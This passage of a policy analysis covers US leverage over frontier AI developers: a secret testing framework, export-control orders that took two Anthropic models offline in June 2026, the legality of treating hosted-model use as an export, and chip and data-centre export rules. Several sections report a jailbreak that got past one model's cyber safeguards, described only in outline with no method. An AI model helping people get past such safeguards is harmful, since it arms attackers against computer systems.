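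A coalition of critics from the left and the right wants the secret framework published. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies have read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly".

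Semafor's columnist thinks the critics are worried about the wrong thing. He compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of accidents, regulation and research. He argues that the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of new developments, including new ways to attack and defend computers, and that the government would want to keep this knowledge private anyway. This is a fair reason to classify the test questions, but a weaker one for hiding which models need testing or what happens to a model that does badly.

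### Who chooses the first users

In July 2026 CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government had gone beyond testing and was now dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both had been giving selected organisations early access to models with strong cyber abilities, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Daybreak. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), which summarised the report, the government now had to approve the partner lists. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary", but CNBC's sources disagreed.

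Both accounts could be partly right. The executive order gives the government a part in selecting early partners, so officials probably had some say. The dispute is over whether a company could refuse. Five weeks earlier Anthropic had lost two models to an export order, and a company in that position might treat a request as an instruction. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, already calls the result a de facto licensing regime, in which officials use export controls to decide whether a model goes to everyone, only to approved users or to no one.

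### Promises backed by threats

On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. It relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has called for "self-policing" by the industry.

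Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's AI policy (his administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI). According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, its tasks include putting the accord into practice, and Clayton may let the companies set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. One model for such a body is FINRA, which is private and licenses and fines Wall Street brokers. But FINRA answers to a federal regulator with statutory powers, and AI has no such regulator.

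MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, said in October that officials would not simply rely on companies' own accounts of their safety work. He suggested that independent auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to check and enforce. For enforcement, he pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility, which mostly apply after something has gone wrong.

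Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and another member of the force, was blunter, vowing to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. He also ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon in the same interview, according to Stan's *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (2026).

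The companies therefore have few binding duties. They must obey export orders, valid demands under the Defense Production Act, the terms of their government contracts and the laws of states such as California. They may lawfully ignore the accord, the testing framework and requests to delay a model, but they rarely do. OpenAI, for example, delayed GPT-5.6 after a government request. The Cato Institute suspects that Michael's threat turns the voluntary agreements into "jawboning", in which officials use the prospect of punishment to get what the law does not let them order.

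Pressure of this kind works well for a single decision, such as holding back one model for two weeks, but it is a poor basis for limits that other countries would match. A government that limited its own developers in return for American restraint would need some assurance that the restraint would last, but the accord can end whenever Trump, his successor or the companies lose interest.

### China's hold on its developers

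China has more formal control before release. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service can influence public opinion, which in practice covers most chatbots. The rules mainly target political content, but MacCarthy thinks officials could easily adapt the review to block models for safety reasons. Because the rules apply to services for the Chinese public, they constrain a company less if it only publishes model weights or sells abroad.

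MacCarthy wrote in July 2026 that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed, with access only for approved users. He thinks China and the United States each fear that the other will use a model to attack its networks. If China does this, Beijing will be able to withhold its companies' most capable models, which it has mostly been unable to do.

There is less evidence about China's controls on travel and investment. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The government also reviews foreign takeovers and can restrict technology exports. Chinese companies rarely challenge it in court the way Anthropic challenged Hegseth. Beijing probably has a tighter hold on any one company than Washington does, but it has many more companies to watch.

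### Whether Washington wants limits

A government's authority over its AI companies helps with global control only if the government wants to use it for that. Trump rejected "globalist" control of AI at the United Nations, and he has called some warnings about AI a "hoax". Kupor argues that slowing down would not stop other countries, because there is "no magical kill switch". In September, Michael opposed both government stakes in AI companies and rules that apply before release, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He preferred to enforce existing laws when products fail. About the Hugging Face attack he said, "I don't know what kind of regulation would stop that from happening."

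A month later he was threatening export controls. The two positions are consistent if the aim is to keep the government free to act rather than to set rules for the companies. An administration with that aim will stop a model it considers dangerous to the country, as this one did in June, but it will not promise in advance to hold its own developers to a standard, and the offer central to the leverage argument requires that promise.

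Supporters of regulation want a statute and an agency to enforce it. At his Senate hearing in 2023, Altman proposed an agency that could license the most capable models and revoke those licences. A statute could define which models need testing and set a deadline for a decision. Companies could appeal to a court, and other governments could read the rules. A licensing requirement would also bind developers that decline to volunteer, which may be the ones that most need watching. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

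Opponents doubt that an agency would know what to test. Semafor's columnist thinks no laboratory or agency can yet certify a model as safe, because safety tests depend on learning from past mistakes. A licence could also protect the largest companies, which can afford the paperwork. I think the first objection is stronger against requiring companies to prove that a model is safe than against requiring them to let outsiders test it. Several companies already accept outside testing.

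Critics of executive power worry instead that the government already has too much discretion. The Cato Institute objects that no agency is clearly responsible for judging whether a company has kept its commitments, and that no published threshold shows when it has broken them. A president could block a model he considered "too woke" and call it a security risk. Seventeen former national security officials, who served under both parties, supported Anthropic and told the D.C. Circuit that its ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also feared that developers would stop building in safeguards that the Pentagon might dislike.

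The government's defenders reply that elected officials, not companies, should decide how the armed forces use a weapon or a tool. Michael welcomed the ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned think tank also backed the Pentagon and pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier AI poses. The argument seems to be that if the technology is as dangerous as its makers claim, they can hardly object when the government takes control of it.

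That reply supports government authority in general more than it supports authority without published reasons. Anthropic went to court twice and won once, so the Cato Institute goes too far when it writes that companies have no way to turn to the courts. Cato's complaint fits export letters better, because BIS can keep its reasons private and companies can't use the usual route to court.

### What Congress has done

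By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a comprehensive AI law nor a statute setting safety duties for frontier developers. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described states moving ahead without federal legislation. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would instead set a federal minimum and leave stricter state laws in place.

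Congress has moved further on chips. Members of both parties want new export limits in the annual defence bill, which was still pending in late November (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Those limits would restrict what foreigners can buy but would not apply to American developers' own models.

The November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special AI panel in the House to protect their own jurisdictions. Trump could also veto any bill, which Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees as a reason for Congress to settle on light rules that he might sign. Overriding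 a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so even with every Democrat in favor, a bill would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

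## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide

The export order that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic in June 2026 is the clearest test so far of a home government's power to withhold hosted AI. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order took effect within hours, but it relied on a reading of export law that no court has reviewed. The government lifted it 18 days later in return for commitments from Anthropic, not from any foreign government.

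### From launch to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, to help them defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards.

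Two days later, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way around those safeguards. Rasser describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick said there was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models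 being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but he did not say why officials believed this.

Anthropic shut both models down for all customers that night but kept its older models running. Fortune (2026) had published the news by 12:25 am, seven hours after the letter arrived.

Anthropic and the government then talked every day for two weeks. On Tuesday 16 June Bloomberg published the letter. Two days later four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they also asked who in the administration could decide to restore access, and they wanted answers by 26 June.

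On that date Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign staff, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use the model again. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick kept the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners the same day.

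Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. When the controls ended, only some American organisations had access to it, and Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other Glasswing partners, some of them foreign. So officials kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 even after dropping the legal requirement.

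Anthropic made several commitments to get the models back. According to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026), the company agreed to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also lists earlier government access to important new models and their safeguards, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

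### Why the order shut out Americans

The order let Americans in the United States keep using both models, but Anthropic cut them off because it couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order covered supply to any place outside the United States. The order also covered foreigners inside the country, and a user's internet address shows roughly where they are but not their citizenship or immigration status. American export rules treat anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as a foreign person, so a French student on a visa in Ohio lost the right to use Fable 5, while a French classmate with a green card kept it.

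To apply the order exactly, Anthropic would have had to check users' passports or immigration papers for a product that it said hundreds of millions of people used. It had no system for doing this, and the order took effect immediately. Guessing users' status would have been risky because violations could bring criminal penalties.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026) points out that this could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. He argues that in the longer run, such a rule would make it hard for American companies to hire the foreign talent that American AI depends on. The second letter removed the restriction on Anthropic's staff after two weeks.

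That letter also avoided the nationality problem by naming organisations. Once Commerce had approved a company and its foreign staff, nobody had to check which employees were American. Such a list suits a specialist product like Mythos 5 but can't cover the general public. An order against a single country would be easier for a company to apply, since it could block most users there by location, although determined users can hide their location.

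*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It made the disruption caused by the order obvious to American customers. But the difficulty of checking nationality would explain the shutdown even if Anthropic had no political motive.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the government's side. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon usable, and presented the export order as a reluctant last resort.

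Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He would not confirm that Jassy had raised the matter with the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member of Congress asked who did the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

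Anthropic described the same jailbreak as narrow, meaning that it unlocks one specific behaviour. It said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. On 12 June it complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. After two weeks of checking, it reported that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless requests.

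The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and how the government handled it. Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same is specific, and someone with the Amazon report could check it, but Anthropic wanted its product back online. The government has published no evidence of its own. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center had tested its old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Center, which Kessler cited for the risk assessment, thought well of the safeguards that had supposedly failed. Officials could reply that even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model this good at hacking.

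Anthropic also warned that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied that standard to everyone, because no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. An important question is therefore whether a jailbreak gives attackers abilities they could not easily get elsewhere. The House members asked Lutnick this, and whether his department had judged all models by the same standard.

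### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The June order was lawful only if several separate claims about export law were true. The first concerns the letter used to issue it. The export regulations (15 C.F.R. 744.22) let BIS privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular item when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. BIS had earlier used "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Such letters are quick partly because BIS does not need agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

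The provision is about particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national in the world, so a Norwegian nurse needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but says that using these grounds for a worldwide requirement "is without precedent".

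Lutnick also cited 50 U.S.C. 4817, a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The House members read a paragraph of that section as requiring consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies such a technology, and they asked whether the department had complied. Kessler told the July hearing that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

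The models also had to be something the export rules cover. The rules apply to "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use an export-controlled product. Model weights fit that definition best. A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have controlled the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration announced four months later that it was dropping it. Mayer Brown thinks Commerce may now have treated a model itself, apart from its weights and source code, as controlled technology for the first time. The letter did not specify which controlled product the models helped anyone make or use.

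The hardest question is whether someone who uses a hosted model receives the technology. Inside the United States, a deemed export happens only when a company "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person. Suppose a Canadian engineer on a work visa joins Anthropic in San Francisco. If she opens the file containing Fable 5's weights, she receives the technology, and the law can treat this as an export to Canada. But when she asks Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet, a server sends back an answer, and she never sees the model's weights, source code or design.

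BIS had treated the second situation as a service. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that using software on a cloud company's servers is not an export if the customer receives neither the technology nor the source code. Companies relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS also explained that potential access to technology does not count as a release, because the technology has not yet been revealed to anyone.

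*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, concludes that calling an ordinary exchange with the model a release is "a considerable stretch". According to the essay, Commerce will probably argue that access amounts to release because it allows distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. A foreign laboratory that sends Fable 5 millions of questions could use the answers to copy some of its abilities. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this.

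The essay responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code. Programmers write human-readable source code and turn it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, with a lot of work. Yet the deemed-export rule covers source code and expressly leaves out object code. The essay argues that if the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make object code a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answers one.

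Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face and distinguishes three things the order might have controlled, each with very different consequences.

| Possible target of the order | Foreigners affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anthropic employees who can reach them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
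| Dangerous answers | Users who obtain such answers | Anthropic's filters may already block them |
| Any use of the model | All users | BIS had treated cloud use as a service |

The government's best argument for restricting ordinary users is in the middle row. If Mythos 5 writes instructions for attacking a power grid, they might count as information needed to use controlled hacking tools, and the user has plainly received them. A ban on all foreign use would then be a precaution, justified only if the filters were too weak to stop such answers, so the legal question depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter named the models but did not mention particular answers, and that answers nobody has requested yet are at most potential access.

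Some export lawyers think the government had the better case. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that the cautious course is to stop a possible leak first and settle the technical questions later. This is a good defence of acting quickly, but it does not explain why using a model counts as a release of technology.

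The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked an exemption for software that its maker has widely distributed. That argument would have been awkward for Anthropic because its better defence is that its users never receive the software.

Using another statute would not have been easy either. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services, so sanctions law may apply more naturally to hosted AI. But the main sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. The Harvard essay considers this route even shakier. Mayer Brown suggests instead that BIS could publish a control with technical thresholds that would apply to every developer. Companies would then at least know in advance which models worried the government.

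The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for foreign employees who could open the weights and weakest for customers. But a government's power over foreign countries depends on controlling customers' access to hosted models. If it could only keep foreign engineers away from the weights, it would have no hosted access to bargain with.

### A lawsuit without a ruling, and a bill

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued on 23 June, asking a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the export statute and the main sanctions law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

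Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no court decided whether use of a hosted model is an export. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat of "arbitrary disruption", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. An order that lasts less than three weeks will usually end before a court can rule on it, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill has little reason to keep suing once it has its product back. Anthropic did not challenge the June letter in court, although it was already in litigation with the Pentagon over the supply chain designation.

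Congress could settle part of the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the order (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Act would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. According to BillTrack50's summary, this would cover a foreign person's use of such items over a network where the access poses a serious risk to national security. The bill's sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in foreign data centres.

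Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Congress thought BIS lacked this power. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. The bill covers remote access to items that BIS already controls, so officials would probably still have to show that a hosted model was such an item.

By 17 November 2026 the bill had not passed the Senate, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to start again. BIS had meanwhile issued its own rule on remote access to chips, which requires licences for sending advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of compute to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Buchanan Ingersoll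 & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Even here BIS relied on its clear power over hardware shipments rather than claiming that every use of a rented chip was an export.

### What the order gained abroad

The order worked very well as a way to withhold a product. Foreign users lost Fable 5 in one evening, and the government did not need any other country's cooperation.

But the order treated allies and adversaries alike. A Canadian hospital and a Chinese military laboratory both lost access, although Lutnick's letter named only users like the laboratory as a danger. The order also took Mythos 5 away for two weeks from organisations that were using it to protect critical systems. Officials worried about cyberattacks had reason to want those organisations to keep it.

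The monthly loss, L in the earlier formula, was probably small for many customers. They could still use Anthropic's older models or OpenAI's models, which the government had not restricted. Rozenshtein wrote in mid-June that officials reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. If Anthropic's tests were right, someone looking for the same software flaws could also have used Kimi K2.7, which no American order could withdraw.

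No published letter or major news report shows Washington asking foreign governments for anything. Lutnick's letters set no condition that Ottawa or Berlin could have met to get Fable 5 back, so the allies could only lobby or wait. Washington bargained with Anthropic and got security reports, computing power for government research and earlier access to new models. The case is therefore strong evidence that the government can make a company obey, but it provides very little evidence about whether other countries would accept limits on their own AI in return for access.

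If anything, the order may have made such an offer harder to believe. An ally that accepted American inspectors would want assurance that its hospitals could keep using their models. In June, countries that had done nothing to provoke Washington lost access because of a dispute between an American company and its own government. European and Canadian politicians took this as a warning about relying on American AI. The small ally in the earlier example refused inspectors because it feared losing access in this way, and that fear looked more reasonable after June 2026.

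Washington also had its own reasons to end the ban quickly. Rozenshtein argued that a long one could shake confidence in the American AI industry. A worldwide shutdown is therefore harder to use as a threat, because it also hurts the government making it. A ban covering only one country would cost American companies much less, so Washington could keep it up for longer, but that country's citizens might still get access through a neighbouring country or switch to a Chinese model.

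The order has had a more lasting effect on American companies. At the July hearing Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate with testing that is formally voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing public rules that apply to everyone. Kessler said he expected the government to write more rules on model releases, though he doubted that more regulation brings more national security.

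Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process with clear standards. Rasser proposes a permanent agency to review the security of frontier models, with emergency powers that it could fit to the problem, for instance by restricting one dangerous function instead of forcing a company to withdraw the whole model. He also wants the agency to work towards mutual recognition with allies, so that each government would accept the others' reviews. An allied government could then know in advance what a model had to pass and who would decide, which even Anthropic had not been told in June 2026. It would also have some reason to expect that a model that passed would stay available.

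## Chips and rented computing as a hold on foreign developers

Chips are the US government's main hold on developers it does not govern. The US government could not withdraw the model Kimi K2.7 in June 2026 because its maker, Moonshot AI, is a Beijing company that answers to the Chinese government. But Moonshot prefers to train its models on American-designed chips in rented data centres outside China, and US law still applies to those chips after they are sold.

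### Whose cooperation a chip needs

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Nvidia and AMD design most of them in the United States. TSMC manufactures the processors in Taiwan with machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. South Korean companies supply most of the high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data.

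| Step | Main companies | What Washington needs to keep the product from China |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD (United States) | Obedience from its own companies |
| Chip-making machines | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan), several American firms | Dutch and Japanese export licensing |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | TSMC's checks on who is ordering |
| Memory | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Compliance by the Korean companies |
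| Data centres | Operators in many countries | Records of who uses the chips, and access for inspectors |

Washington has the least control over chipmaking machines. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines, which print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, to China. In 2023, after American lobbying, the Netherlands and Japan also restricted exports of some older machines. These decisions largely determine how advanced a chip Chinese factories can make, so a change of government in The Hague could undo more of the American policy than a court defeat in Washington could.

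### How American law reaches foreign factories

Washington relies less on consent when it deals with factories, because the foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology or equipment. The rule has several versions, most of which depend on both how a product was made and who will receive it.

If a company in Shenzhen designs an AI processor and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan, TSMC needs a licence from BIS to deliver it, even if the chip never enters the United States. American law covers the chip because TSMC's production lines contain American machines. TSMC has good reason to comply, since it needs American equipment and its biggest customers are American. When BIS applied a version of the rule to Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

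Washington can't send inspectors into a Taiwanese factory uninvited, but it gets around this limit on enforcing its laws abroad by making the factory's access to new machines depend on compliance.

BIS has kept extending the rule. In October 2023 it added 13 Chinese chip-design entities to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, under terms that require any foundry to get a licence before making their chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) created two more versions, one for certain chip-making equipment and one for listed companies involved in making advanced chips, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). The same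 package added controls on high-bandwidth memory, as ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* notes. BIS exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, but not equipment from South Korea or Taiwan, so allies that write their own rules seem to get more freedom from American ones.

South Korea's memory makers are also exposed because their factories in China need American tools. Samsung and SK hynix lost their standing permission to import these tools and now depend on annual licences, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a post on a data-centre contractor's blog. Washington can therefore reconsider their access every year.

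A buyer can still hide its identity from a foundry. In 2024 a chip that TSMC had made for another company turned up inside a Huawei processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which covers foundries and the companies that package chips. Foundries must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise or BIS trusts the designer.

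### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

The present controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's access to advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment. The chip limits depended on performance, so Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits to cover those chips too, and Nvidia responded with an even weaker chip, the H20.

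From November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also required a licence for sales of restricted chips to any company whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The buyer's own location made no difference, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates. A Chinese company could therefore no longer buy these chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence.

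The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week in January 2025, covered nearly the whole world and sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen allies had the easiest access to advanced chips, and companies based there or in the United States could get general approval to build data centres abroad, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Countries in the middle tier faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The stated aim was a "trusted technology ecosystem" that kept advanced AI from adversaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes objections from chip executives, who thought the rule would stifle development, and from EU officials, who worried about their own supply.

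Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 BIS formally removed it. The rule came closer than any other American measure to rationing the world's AI computing power, and it had a serious chance of becoming the basis for a bargain with dozens of governments. Its failure is evidence that American companies and allies can stop such a scheme before China has to act.

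The administration then loosened its policy towards China, allowing H20 sales again in July 2025 after halting them in April. Sims reports in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was no longer Nvidia's fastest product, and that officials also hoped to keep China reliant on American chips. By August, the Chinese government was warning Chinese AI companies not to buy the H20.

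In January 2026 BIS went further and agreed to consider licences for the much stronger H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2026), total shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers, an outside laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the country, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. The US government also takes a 25 percent cut, according to Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*.

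### The rule of November 2026

Under these rules, a Chinese company could not buy the best chips in Malaysia, but it could apparently rent time on chips that a Malaysian company had bought. BIS's old advice on cloud services seemed to allow this. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

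BIS released an interim final rule to close this gap in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Its centrepiece is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24, which requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre when

- the data centre is anywhere outside the United States;
- it provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 units of computing performance to covered customers, either alone or together with linked data centres;
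- those customers have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran;
- the sender knows this or is aware of a high probability of it.

Under the parent test, a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is in Hangzhou counts as Chinese, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore. BIS also expects sellers to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, so that a company can't avoid the test by restructuring. If a data centre will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knew.

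BIS measures the threshold in total processing performance (TPP), the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. So

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

and a data centre crosses the threshold with its 758th H100. For Nvidia's newer B300, with a TPP of 54,000, the figure is 223 chips.

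That is a small cluster by the standards of frontier AI. At 40 percent of their peak speed, a plausible rate for training, 758 H100s would perform about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. They would need about five months to match Epoch AI's estimate of the computing used for DeepSeek-R1, and more than ten years to reach the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in California's law. The limit also counts all covered customers together, so ten Chinese companies renting 80 H100s each would exceed it. Chinese developers can still rent enough for experiments, but probably not enough to train a flagship model in a useful time.

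The rule also applies after the sale. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and now wants to rent 800 of them to a Chinese developer. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, so the operator needs an American licence even though the chips have not moved.

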